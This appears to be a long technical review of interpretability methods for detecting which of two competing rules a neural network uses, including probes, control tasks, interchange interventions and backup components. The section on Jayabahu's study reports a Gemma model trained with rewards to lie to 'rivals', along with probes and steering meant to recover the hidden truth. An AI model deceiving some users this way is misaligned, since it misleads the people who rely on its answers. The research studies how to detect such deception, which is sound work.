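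Each document in the language is a series of statements that assign values to entities' attributes, followed by a question about one attribute of one entity. The correct answer is the most recent value. For example, a document might contain three statements that Anna's city is Rome, then one that it is Oslo, with statements about other entities in between, followed by a question about Anna's city. Oslo is both the most recent value and the rarest. If ties go to the later value, "take the most recent value" and "take the rarest value" give the same answer in every training document.

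Liao and Liang trained transformers with 26 million parameters in 25 settings. The settings combined five counts of how often the old value was repeated (3, 5, 8, 12 and 16) with five typical distances between the last update and the question. They trained three models in each setting, using different seeds, which fix random choices such as the starting weights. All 75 models were at least 99.9% accurate on new documents of the same kind.

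To separate the rules, Liao and Liang made a new document in which they kept the first copy of the old value and changed the other copies to the new value. In the example, the sequence Rome, Rome, Rome, Oslo becomes Rome, Oslo, Oslo, Oslo. The most recent value is still Oslo, but the rarest is now Rome. The document's length, the correct answer and its position stay the same.

They then measured how the edit changed the logit difference between the old value and the new one. An increase means the network favours rare values, and a decrease means it favours repeated ones. A network that used only recency would show no consistent change. For each run, they mainly report the share of documents in which the difference increased.

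This share differed by more than 0.3 between seeds in 13 of the 25 settings. The largest difference was in a setting with three repetitions and a typical distance of eight statements, where the shares were 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977. The sampling error from using a few hundred documents is at most about 0.025, so someone who had trained only the first network would have confidently concluded that it favoured repeated values, while someone who had trained only the third would have concluded the opposite.

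However, the share reflects only the direction of each change, not its size. In the first of these runs, the median change was −0.024, which alters the odds by about 2%. Repetition therefore had almost no effect on that network's output, as would be expected if it used recency alone. In the third run, the median was about 0.9 for documents with fewer copies of the old value and 1.5 for those with more, which multiplies the odds by roughly 2.4 and 4.4 (author's calculation). The seeds in this setting therefore differed mainly in whether the network was sensitive to rarity at all. Liao and Liang likewise interpret the results for three repetitions as undetermined, not as a reversal.

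Training reduces a loss, which measures the error in the network's predictions on training documents. This loss cannot distinguish between rules that produce the same predictions. If one network uses recency and another uses rarity, but both assign the same probabilities on every training document, their losses are equal. More documents from the same source would not separate them, because the rules agree on those as well.

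The choice then depends on other parts of training, such as the starting weights and the schedule for shrinking the updates. When Liao and Liang doubled the length of that schedule but kept the same seed and data, the share changed by as much as 0.55 in some settings.

With 12 repetitions, four of the five settings gave shares above 0.95 in all three runs, so something in training consistently favoured sensitivity to rarity there despite the equal losses. Liao and Liang conclude that the data determine when a mechanism appears but not which one. This fits the settings with three repetitions well but seems too strong for those four.

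The timing of learning was much more stable across replications. Every statement has four tokens, so the distance from the answer to the end of the document depends only on how many statements follow the update. A network can ignore the question, copy whatever is at one fixed distance from the end, and be right whenever the answer is there. With three equally likely distances, this shortcut is right at most a third of the time. In two such settings that Liao and Liang examined, networks came within 2% of that limit before they learned to look up the entity in the question.

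Repeating the old value more often made networks escape the shortcut earlier. Averaged over the five distances, they escaped after 4,220 to 6,100 steps with three repetitions, 1,740 to 2,660 with five, and 740 to 1,180 with eight, depending on the seed. In 65 of the 75 runs, the same network showed a stronger effect on documents with more copies of the old value, whichever direction the effect took in that run.

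The edit can mislead if an experimenter applies it before the network has learned the task. At the last test before the escape, 32 of the 75 runs had shares below 0.20. These networks could not yet match a question to its entity, so they were not choosing between recency and rarity, and their low shares were not evidence of a strong preference for repeated values. A network's preference can also change after it has learned the task. One run had perfect accuracy from step 6,000 but leaned towards repeated values until step 10,000 and towards rare values from step 12,000, and neither its accuracy nor its loss showed the change. A conflict test therefore describes one network at one point in training, and claims about the effects of a kind of training data need several runs.

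### Breaking one rule in the prompt

Another way to separate rules that always hold together is to break one and check whether the network still follows the other. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) call this rule extrapolation in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*. In one of their languages, every training sequence follows two rules: all the a's come before the b's, and there are equal numbers of each. The prompt "bbaab" breaks the order rule, but adding one more a would still make the counts equal.

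They trained several kinds of network on six languages. The table compares transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Chance is the score of a model that picks each token with equal probability.

| Language | Rule that can still hold | Chance after a broken prompt | Transformer, ordinary prompts | Transformer, broken prompts | LSTM, broken prompts |
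|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then as many b's | Equal counts | 0.154 | 1.000 | 0.657 | 0.376 |
| a's, then as many b's, then as many c's | Equal counts | 0.003 | 1.000 | 0.187 | 0.068 |
| Nested brackets and parentheses | Brackets match and nest | 0.127 | 0.974 | 0.980 | 0.543 |
| Paired brackets and parentheses, nesting optional | Brackets match | 0.127 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| b's, then an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 0.500 | 0.158 | 0.067 | 1.000 |
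| A b, then any sequence with an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 0.500 | 0.393 | 0.445 | 0.862 |

In the first four languages, the transformers followed the remaining rule far more often than chance, which is evidence that they had not learned the two rules as one inseparable pattern. The last two languages provide little evidence about transformers, because the transformers failed to follow the even-number rule on ordinary prompts too. Mészáros and colleagues attribute this to transformers' known difficulty telling whether a count is odd or even.

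Mészáros and colleagues report the highest accuracy reached for each rule, which makes the results look somewhat better than a typical measurement would. The average for the first language, 0.657, also combines two situations. After "bbaab", the network has to write an a directly after a b, which never happens in training. After "baaa", it only has to add b's, and it saw a's followed by b's in training. Only the first prompt sets the counting rule against a learned habit, so the average does not show how often counting overrides that habit.

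A model can also score highly on a rule without having learned it. A simple linear model scored 1.000 on the order rule in the first language because it ended every sequence immediately. An empty continuation satisfies the rule because it contains no a after a b.

### Learning languages with a consistent ranking

The tests so far examine what a network does after training, but how quickly it learns can also show whether it is biased toward ranked rules. McCoy and colleagues tested this with LSTMs and the four syllable constraints. They first meta-trained a network, that is, they searched for starting weights from which it could learn many different languages quickly. The search used 20,000 artificial languages, each with its own sounds and one ranking of the constraints.

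After seeing 100 examples of a new language, the meta-trained network got 98.8% of new words exactly right, compared with 6.5% for a network with random starting weights. McCoy and colleagues then built languages without a consistent ranking by choosing a separate ranking for each pattern of consonants and vowels. A language might treat words of two vowels according to one ranking and words of three vowels according to another. Each outcome was possible under some ranking, but usually no single ranking produced them all.

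The measure of difficulty was the number of examples a network needed to reach 95% accuracy. The meta-trained network needed 97.1 times as many examples for inconsistent languages as for consistent ones, while the network with random starting weights needed only 3.6 times as many. The smaller ratio is a useful baseline because inconsistent languages have more separate facts to learn and would be harder for almost any learner.

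The meta-trained network also generalised from one kind of word to another. If a language adds a consonant to the front of a word made of a vowel and a consonant, its ranking implies that it also adds one to a lone vowel. For each of the 24 implications of this sort in their set of languages, McCoy and colleagues trained networks only on the first kind of word and tested them on the second. The randomly initialised network did poorly, while the meta-trained one did well, which it could not have done with just a list of memorised words.

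The meta-trained network may not represent a ranking, because the test languages combined new sets of sounds with the same eight input-output mappings used in meta-training. A network could store the eight mappings separately, use the first examples to identify the right one, and apply it to the new sounds. It would then learn consistent languages quickly and draw all 24 implications without storing any constraint or rank. A stronger test would leave one of the eight mappings out of meta-training and check whether the network still learned it quickly.

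The network's accuracy fell to 59% on words of six sounds, one more than the longest words in meta-training. A network that imitates a ranking with weights could fail this way, but so could one that stored eight patterns or one that handles unfamiliar lengths badly.

Behaviour can therefore show which rule wins on which inputs, but not how the network produces that result. The mail filter with weights of 4, 2 and 1 gives the same results as a filter built from gates for all eight combinations of sender, attachment and link, so no set of test messages can distinguish them.

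## Does the losing rule remain readable inside the network?

The weighted and gated mail filters still differ in their internal activity. When a known sender sends an attachment, only the weighted filter contains a vote to block the message. Researchers use linear probes to look for such traces of a losing rule.

To train a probe, researchers run the network on many inputs and record its activations at one layer and one token position. They label each input with the answer the losing rule would give, regardless of what the network answered, and fit the probe to predict these labels. They then test the probe on new inputs where the rules conflict, because when the rules agree, a probe that detected only the answer the network was about to give would score just as well as one that detected the losing rule's answer.

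If the probe can read the losing rule's answer on conflict inputs, the network probably computed that answer and then overruled it, because a network that skipped the rule would not have the answer. This inference is strong only if the answer can't easily be read from the input itself. The attachment rule's answer depends only on whether there is an attachment, so a probe could read it from a copy of the input even if the network never applied the rule. Reading the answer would be better evidence if the rule multiplied two numbers, because the input does not contain their product. Even then, the probe could succeed whether the rules vote or a gate blocks the losing answer after the network has computed it.

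Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance, 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 is a perfectly reversed one.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob", so answering correctly is the losing rule in Bob's prompts. In one set, the model judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never".

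Mallen and colleagues trained probes to predict the correct answer on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. Such a probe could follow either the correct answer or the output the model is about to give, which are the same for Alice but differ for Bob. Each result is the share a probe recovered of the gap between the scores of two last-layer probes. The lower score comes from a probe that reads Bob's answers, and the upper score comes from one that reads correct answers on Alice's prompts.

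The best method, a probe that uses the activations for both possible answers to a question, recovered 89% of the gap. When trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

Probes on middle layers usually matched the correct answer, but probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. The last layer still contained the correct answer, however. A probe trained there on Bob's own prompts, with correct labels, had an AUROC of about 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice.

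Some of the 12 sets give better evidence of an override than others. In the addition set, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so the model has to work out the true sum to apply Bob's rule. A correct answer that is readable inside the network may therefore be a step in applying Bob's rule. In the sentence set, the model can apply Bob's rule just by looking for negation words, yet the best method still recovered 86% of the gap on hard questions. This is better evidence that the models computed an answer they did not need.

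Perhaps the losing rule remained readable because the fine-tuning trained only a small addition to each model's weights, which left most of the original computation unchanged. But when Mallen and colleagues retrained all the weights, the best method's share fell only from 76% to 69%, averaged over all but the largest model.

### Labels with two meanings

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report the bit to an ally and its opposite to a rival. The paper shows that a probe trained on ally prompts can fail on rival prompts even when the true bit is perfectly readable. On ally prompts, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so the probe's labels cannot determine which of the two it learns to read, a problem Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. On rival prompts the two are opposites, so the probe's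 AUROC for the true bit and its AUROC for the prescribed answer always sum to 1.

The main test used a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned from rewards to lie to rivals, and did so every time. A probe trained only on ally prompts had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit at the last layer, over three training runs. A probe trained on both ally and rival prompts scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the bit was still readable, and the first probe's low score did not mean that the model had hidden or lost it. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the clearer labels may not explain the whole improvement.

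Small changes in the prompt can expose the same ambiguity. Jayabahu tested two probes on one version of the instructions for Llama-3.1-8B. One was trained on that version and the other on a different version. Both were perfect on ally prompts, but on the same rival prompts the first had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second had 0.986.

In this game the probe may just be reading a retained copy of the bit, so Jayabahu built a version in which the model has to infer the bit. For example, a prompt might give the lengths of two queues and define the bit as 1 if the first is shorter. In Gemma, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas it could read a stated bit by layer 4. The delay is evidence that the model computed the bit, but no model lied reliably in this version.

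Even an inferred bit does not show that there was a losing rule. The lie is always the opposite of the truth, so the model needs the true bit to lie, and that bit is readable whether or not a separate honesty rule competed with the lie.

### Conflicting examples in a prompt

Two rules compete more plainly when a prompt contains contradictory examples. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, studied two such tasks on four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In the first task, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to infer which from solved examples. One prompt gives 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8, 7 ? 2 = 5 and 9 ? 4 = 13, then asks for 6 ? 3. The third example implies subtraction and an answer of 3, while the other three imply addition and an answer of 9. In the second task, the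 model learns invented words for colours and objects, and one example gives the wrong meaning.

A single corrupted example reduced accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58 on the arithmetic task. When the corrupted example turned a correct arithmetic answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the corrupted operator 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B. A random choice between the two wrong operators would give 50%.

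Jiao and colleagues trained a probe for each operator at each layer to detect whether any example in the prompt used it. When no examples were corrupted, the probes' confidence was high only for the correct operator. One corrupted example raised confidence in the corrupted operator well above its level without corruption, while the correct operator remained readable. Both signals emerged mainly in early to middle layers, roughly layers 5 to 20.

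To find when the models began to favour an answer, Jiao and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers. For this test, they asked for the operation's name, not the numerical result. Both operators had low probabilities until the late layers. At the latest layer they list, corrupting one example lowered the correct operator's average probability from 0.532 to 0.393 and raised the corrupted operator's from 0.000 to 0.221. They conclude that middle layers encode both rules and late layers resolve the conflict. The averages do not show how complete that resolution is, since 0.221 could come from a few prompts where the corrupted rule won or from many where it kept some probability.

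These probes detect only that an example uses subtraction, which a model could register without computing the losing answer, 6 − 3 = 3. A probe trained to read the answer 3 would test directly whether the model computes it. The digits in the examples also reveal the operator, since an answer smaller than the first number implies subtraction. A baseline classifier trained only on the digits would show how much of the probes' success depends on the model.

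Jiao and colleagues then identified two kinds of attention head:

- Vulnerability heads, mostly in early to middle layers, attend heavily to particular examples and change their output sharply when one of those examples is corrupt.
- Susceptible heads, mostly in late layers, lose the most support for the correct rule over the corrupted one when a corrupt example appears.

Masking eight vulnerability heads in Llama-3.2-3B improved accuracy on corrupted arithmetic prompts by 11.12%, and masking five susceptible heads in Qwen3-0.6B improved it by 10.33%. These gains are relative, so an 11.12% gain would raise an accuracy of 60% to about 66.7%. Only these two of the 24 combinations of model, head type and number of heads gained more than 10%, and no gain in Qwen3-4B reached 2%. But masking random heads always reduced accuracy, so the vulnerability and susceptible heads do seem to contribute to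 the errors.

In Qwen3-4B, the two tasks shared 10 of their 20 most susceptible heads and 4 of their 20 most vulnerable heads. This suggests that some late processing of conflicts is general. The overlap is not evidence of an explicit ordering of rules, because a head that copied any kind of answer from the examples could be among the most susceptible in both tasks.

### What the probe learns by itself

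A probe is a trained model too, so it may learn a property that the network never computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem with probes for parts of speech, which could succeed by memorising that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. To measure how well a probe can memorise, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The probe can learn this control task only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

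On ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, which gives a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did equally well on parts of speech, but the control task with random labels shows that the second could learn almost any labelling of words. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on parts of speech.

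Control tasks have been criticised because random labels may not isolate the probe's own contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe, which scored 74.48% on random labels even though the paper's other tests suggested that it learned little by itself. A high control score can reflect the activations as well as the probe, because activations encode which word the network is reading, and that is all a probe needs for this control task.

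The right control depends on which shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a written chain of reasoning would succeed. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position. One control shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

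Another safeguard is to choose a property that the probe cannot compute from simpler ones. In Jayabahu's queue task, the answer depends on which queue is longer and whether the prompt asks for "more" or "fewer". Changing either fact flips the answer, so no weighted sum of the two gives the right answer in all four cases. If a linear probe finds the answer, it could not have computed it from those two facts alone, whereas a probe with a hidden layer could have.

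### Rules that lose during training

Sometimes a network never learns to compute the losing rule, so there is nothing to override. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained small networks on rows of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 contained an easy feature, which a weighted sum can extract, and the other 16 contained a hard feature, which requires combining bits as in the queue task. Although the hard feature matched the correct label 90% of the time and the easy feature only 80%, the networks relied more on the easy feature.

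Probes could read the hard feature reliably only in networks that used it, and nonlinear probes did little better. Individual bits from the hard half could still be read with about 80% accuracy even when that half did not help predict the label. These networks had apparently kept some of the information needed to compute the hard feature without computing it, so they had no suppressed answer to fall back on if the easy feature disappeared.

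Hermann and Lampinen also trained image networks on objects whose colour and shape each predicted the label perfectly. Colour became almost perfectly readable, while shape was much less readable, and in some layers less so than in an untrained network. Features that lost were often still partly readable, but their readability should be compared with that in an untrained network. Colour was already perfectly readable from the last convolutional layer of one untrained network, so being able to read a feature after training does not show that the network learned a rule based on it.

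*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) found that networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features as training data grows, if the complex features improve predictions enough to justify the extra complexity.

However, a rule that leaves only a faint trace may still be important. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network, from a 2024 study by Lampinen and others, that learned to report an easy and a hard feature separately and generalised perfectly on both. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variation in the activations just before the output, but the hard one explained only about 5%. An analysis that looked for the largest patterns would mostly find the easy feature. *Representation biases* gives homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. It allows a computer to calculate with encrypted values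 without decrypting them, so a simple probe would fail to find those values even though the result depends on them.

A failed linear probe therefore shows only that the probe found no weighted sum of the activations, at one layer and position, that predicts the losing answer on the test inputs. The network may encode the answer nonlinearly or at another position, or the probe may have learned to follow something else from its training labels, as on Jayabahu's ally prompts. Failure is stronger evidence that the network skipped the rule if nonlinear probes and probes at other layers and positions also fail, but the same methods find the rule's answer on inputs where the rule wins.

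### Readable but unused

A network can contain a readable answer that has no effect on its output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined transformers that count objects in images. In the last layer, probes could read the count from activations at the objects' positions, but patching those activations no longer changed the prediction. In middle layers, patching activations at the same positions did change predictions, even though probes recovered little about the count. Probe results can therefore overstate or understate how much a signal affects the output.

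The direction a probe uses may also differ from the one the network uses. In a test of truthful and deceptive answers, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026) found that the features most closely aligned with a truth probe were not necessarily the ones driving the model's behaviour.

A probe that seems to find a losing answer may instead have found the next candidate the model is about to mention. Models that reason in writing often mention several candidate answers before choosing one. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), swapping internal states often changed which candidate the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The experiment was exploratory and did not define in advance how small a change would count as no effect.

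Jayabahu tested whether the models used the information the probes detected by steering along the probes' directions. In the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, adding the direction from the more accurate truth probe made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a version that lied because of its instructions, the direction from the less accurate, ally-trained probe had the larger effect. When the true bit was 1, steering with it at layer 32 produced shares of truthful answers ranging from 0.161 to 0.929, while the better probe's direction produced a range of only 0.365 to 0.524. Both tests added the same vector to every prompt, so they could not distinguish a change in the represented truth from a general bias towards answering "1".

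A small effect is especially hard to interpret for a losing rule, which should have little effect on the output anyway. A more informative test would disable the winning rule and check whether the output then follows the answer the probe read.

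## Which interventions show that one rule is suppressing another?

If a network computes a default and an exception suppresses it, disabling the exception should bring back the default's answer. But the answer may not return even if the network did compute it, for example because another component starts suppressing it instead. The answer may also return when the exception never suppressed the default and only had a stronger effect on the output. An intervention is therefore informative only if researchers have worked out what result to expect in each case.

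Recording a network's inputs and outputs cannot replace these experiments. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies networks in which a pointer selects which part of the input determines the answer, much as an exception determines which rule's answer the network gives. For any causal model inferred from inputs and outputs alone, however many are recorded, some network fits the whole record, yet the model mispredicts the results of at least 36% of a set of small interventions inside that network.

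### An override as a causal model

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for testing such predictions. Researchers write a small causal model, a set of variables with a formula for computing each one from the others, and propose a location in the network for each variable. They test the proposal with interchange interventions, which replace the activation at a location with the activation from a different input. They then check whether the network's output matches the causal model's output after the same swap.

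Their example is a network that adds three numbers. The causal model adds the first two, stores the result, and adds the third. For the input 1, 2, 3 it gives 6. Replacing its stored sum with the one from 4, 5, 6 should give 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12 when the values at one location are replaced with those from 4, 5, 6, and it matches the model for every other pair of inputs, that location carries the sum of the first two numbers and the network uses it.

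An override needs three variables: the default's answer D, the exception's answer X, and E, which is 1 if the exception applies and 0 otherwise. The output is X when E = 1 and D when E = 0.

Take a network that forms English past tenses by adding "-ed" unless the verb is irregular. For "go", D is "goed", E is 1 and X is "went". For "walk", D is "walked" and E is 0. The causal model then makes these predictions:

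| Copied variable | Taken from | Inserted into | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | walk | go | went (no change) |
| D | jump | walk | jumped |
| X | sing | go | sang |
| E | walk | go | goed |
| D and E | walk | go | walked |

Copying D alone into "go" has no effect, so it can't show whether the researcher has found the right location. Copying D and E together can, because the output should then follow whichever default answer the researcher inserts. The joint swap also helps rule out general damage to the network, which could stop it from producing "went" but would be unlikely to make it produce "walked" after one swap and "jumped" after another.

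Copying E alone should produce "goed", which shows that the network can apply the default to "go", though perhaps only after the swap. A network that checks for an exception first and then runs only one procedure would also produce "goed" if the swap came early enough. To show that the default's answer was already present, the researcher has to swap E at a layer after that answer has formed.

The model contains no variable for rank. To represent rank explicitly, it would need a fourth variable, R, that determines whether the exception overrides the default when both apply. Interchange interventions can only insert values that occur on real inputs, so if the exception outranks the default on every input, swapping R changes nothing. Testing for R requires inputs that rank the same two rules differently, or an edit that gives R a value the network never produces by itself.

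### The same override in numbers

Suppose a network chooses between outputs A, B and C by picking the one with the highest logit, and all three logits start at 0. The default rule adds 3 to A's logit. The exception subtracts 5 from A's logit and adds 2 to B's. When both rules apply, the logits are −2 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, so the network picks B. The logit difference, A minus B, is −4.

Removing the exception leaves A with a logit of 3 and B with 0, so the network chooses A, the default's answer. Removing the default leaves A with −5 and B with 2, so the network still chooses B. An experimenter who recorded only the chosen output would see no change from removing the default and might conclude that the network had never computed it. But the logit difference (A minus B) falls from −4 to −7, which shows that it had. The change is much harder to see in probabilities. With only A and B in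 the comparison, B's probability rises from 98.2% to 99.9% (author's calculation).

Uncovering the default does not alone show that the exception was suppressing it. The table compares the exception above with one that only adds to B's logit and one that switches the default off. Each cell gives the logits of A and B, with their difference in brackets.

| What the exception does | Nothing removed | Default removed | Exception removed |
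|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 5 from A and adds 2 to B | −2, 2 (−4) | −5, 2 (−7) | 3, 0 (+3) |
| Adds 7 to B | 3, 7 (−4) | 0, 7 (−7) | 3, 0 (+3) |
| Switches the default off and adds 4 to B | 0, 4 (−4) | 0, 4 (−4) | 3, 0 (+3) |

An exception that adds 7 to B overrides the default without suppressing it, yet it gives the same logit differences between A and B as the subtracting exception in all three conditions. Comparing A with a third candidate, C, distinguishes the two. With nothing removed, A is 2 below C if the exception subtracts from A, and 3 above C if it only adds to B. If the exception instead gates the default off, removing the default has no effect even on the logits, because it is already off.

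The result also depends on how researchers remove the exception. If they replace its output with its average over inputs where it always applies, that average is still −5 for A and +2 for B, so the replacement changes nothing. If they average over general text in which the exception applies to one input in ten, the average is −0.5 for A and +0.2 for B, and the model gives the default's answer.

### When a backup takes over

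The subtracting exception could also have a backup. The backup does nothing while the exception is working, but if the exception disappears, it subtracts 4 from A and adds 2 to B.

Removing the exception now leaves A with 3 − 4 = −1 and B with 2, so B still wins. The logit difference moves only from −4 to −3. An experimenter who stopped here could wrongly conclude that the exception hardly matters, although it contributes 7 to the difference, and that no default favours A. Removing the backup alone changes nothing, because it was inactive. Only removing both leaves A with 3 and B with 0.

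A researcher who has already located the backup can also remove the exception while keeping the backup inactive, as it was in the ordinary run. This measures the exception's direct effect, without the backup compensating for the removal, and again gives A 3 and B 0.

Language models do repair themselves in roughly this way. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might be expected to encourage backups. An ablation usually affected only a few later layers. This narrows the search for the backup, whose activity should change when the main component is removed.

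McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the model's most likely next token. This could hide part of an ablation's effect even if no backup component takes over. For example, if a late layer halves A's score, removing a component that adds 4 to A lowers the final score by only 2.

### Pre-emption and overdetermination

Philosophers of causation met these problems long before interpretability researchers did. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that most causal experiments on networks assume a theory that David Lewis formalised in 1973. On this theory, one event depends causally on another if it happens when the other does and would not have happened without it. Ablation tests the second condition, whether the event would have happened without the other.

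The standard example of the difficulty is two people, Suzy and Billy, throwing stones at a bottle. In overdetermination, both stones hit at once and either would have been enough to break the bottle, so the break doesn't depend on either one alone. In pre-emption, Suzy's stone arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she had not thrown. The backup described above is a case of pre-emption. Mueller classes self-repair as pre-emption, along with the backup attention heads that other researchers had found in the small language model GPT-2.

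Philosophers have proposed more refined tests. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) discusses the Halpern–Pearl theory, which considers interventions that leave some variables undisturbed. Removing the exception while the backup stays inactive applies the same idea.

Two components can share the suppression in at least four ways. In every row below, the default adds 3 to A and the logit difference is −4 before anything is removed (author's calculation).

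| How the two suppressors work | First removed | Second removed | Both removed | Second's activity once the first is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emption: the second is the silent backup above | −3 | −4 | +3 | Rises from zero |
| Overdetermination: either alone has the full effect | −4 | −4 | +3 | Unchanged |
| Addition: each takes 2.5 from A and adds 1 to B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +3 | Unchanged |
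| Both required: neither works alone | +3 | +3 | +3 | Unchanged |

Removing both components gives +3 in every case, so this result has to be interpreted alongside the single removals. Pre-emption and overdetermination produce the same outputs if the backup is as strong as the original, and then only the second component's activity distinguishes them. Removing the default as well should bring the difference to 0 in all four cases, which would confirm that the +3 came from the default and not from damage caused by the removals.

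Finding the right pair of components is the hard part. For pre-emption, a researcher can remove the components already known to matter and search again for newly active ones. Mueller notes that with overdetermination there are no such known components to start from. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three (author's calculation), so exhaustive search soon becomes impractical. Mueller suggests injecting high activations into inactive components as well as ablating active ones. In the worked case, a researcher could force the backup on and see its effect without first removing the exception.

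It's unclear how often simultaneous overdetermination occurs. In 2024, Mueller wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that causes in networks usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. There was better evidence for pre-emption.

Causal dependence can also hold at each step of a chain but not from the first event to the last. In another standard example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, suppose one component activates both a default that adds 3 to A and a suppressor that subtracts 3 from A. Removing that component leaves the output unchanged, even though the default and the suppressor both depend on it and both affect A.

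Measuring effects on the output will therefore miss much of how an overridden rule works. Mueller shows an alternative in Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue numbered lists. An earlier circuit for this behaviour included a feature for the next item in a sequence, but none of the components that activate it. Mueller measured effects on that feature's activation instead of the output, and found a chain from detectors for single numbers, through detectors for lists of numbers, to detectors for increasing sequences. For an override, the equivalent is to measure effects on the component that carries the default rule's answer, which should respond even when the exception hides that answer from the output.

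### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Circuit researchers face the same ambiguity when they decide which connections belong to a circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways several components can feed into one. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER sums their contributions. In the table above, the pair in which both suppressors are required forms an AND gate, the overdetermining pair forms an OR gate, and the additive pair forms an ADDER.

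Two kinds of patching reveal different gates. Noising starts from a run on an ordinary prompt and inserts activations from an altered prompt. Denoising starts from a run on the altered prompt and restores activations from the ordinary one. If two senders form an OR gate, noising one has no effect because the other still works, but restoring either brings the behaviour back. If they form an AND gate, noising either stops the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. Both methods affect an ADDER, so Chen and colleagues label a connection AND if only noising has an effect, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do.

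Most methods for finding circuits use noising, so they tend to miss redundant parts. A method that removes connections one at a time will discard the first input to an OR gate that it tests, because the second can still activate the gate. It will then keep the second, because no other input remains. Reversing the search order makes it keep the other input instead.

Chen and colleagues tested their AND, OR and ADDER labels in GPT-2 small on a task where the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". They removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the output probabilities changed. Removing two connections had about the same effect as removing one for AND gates, but a much larger effect for ADDERs. Removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect, but this is weak evidence for the OR label because the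 labelling had already selected connections that noising missed.

The functions of the sending components give more independent evidence. OR gates almost always joined components that earlier work had assigned the same function, as expected if those components back each other up, while AND gates usually joined components with different functions. The relative numbers of the three gate types are less informative because they depended heavily on the search method.

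These gate types do not cover every override. The mail filter's gate lets the default through only if the exception is absent ("default and not exception"). No combination of AND and OR gates can do this, because activating another sender never switches their output off. An ADDER can include a negative contribution, such as the exception's −5, but this subtracts from the total while the default keeps running.

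Denoising can also miss a pre-empted backup. The backup is inactive in the ordinary run, while the exception is working, so copying the backup's activation from that run only copies an inactive state. Denoising does find both members of an overdetermining pair, because both are active in the ordinary run. To find an inactive backup, a researcher has to remove the exception and let the backup respond, or activate the backup directly.

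### Networks that work differently on different inputs

The causal model of an override assumes that D, E and X have the same locations and roles on every input. A real network often fits this model on only some inputs. If 70% of interchange interventions give the predicted output, the causal model could be mostly right, or it could be misdescribing a different mechanism.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, assign different causal models to different inputs. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. Through layer 4, the network held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it held only the total. Between those layers, causal models in which the network had added just two of the numbers were partly accurate.

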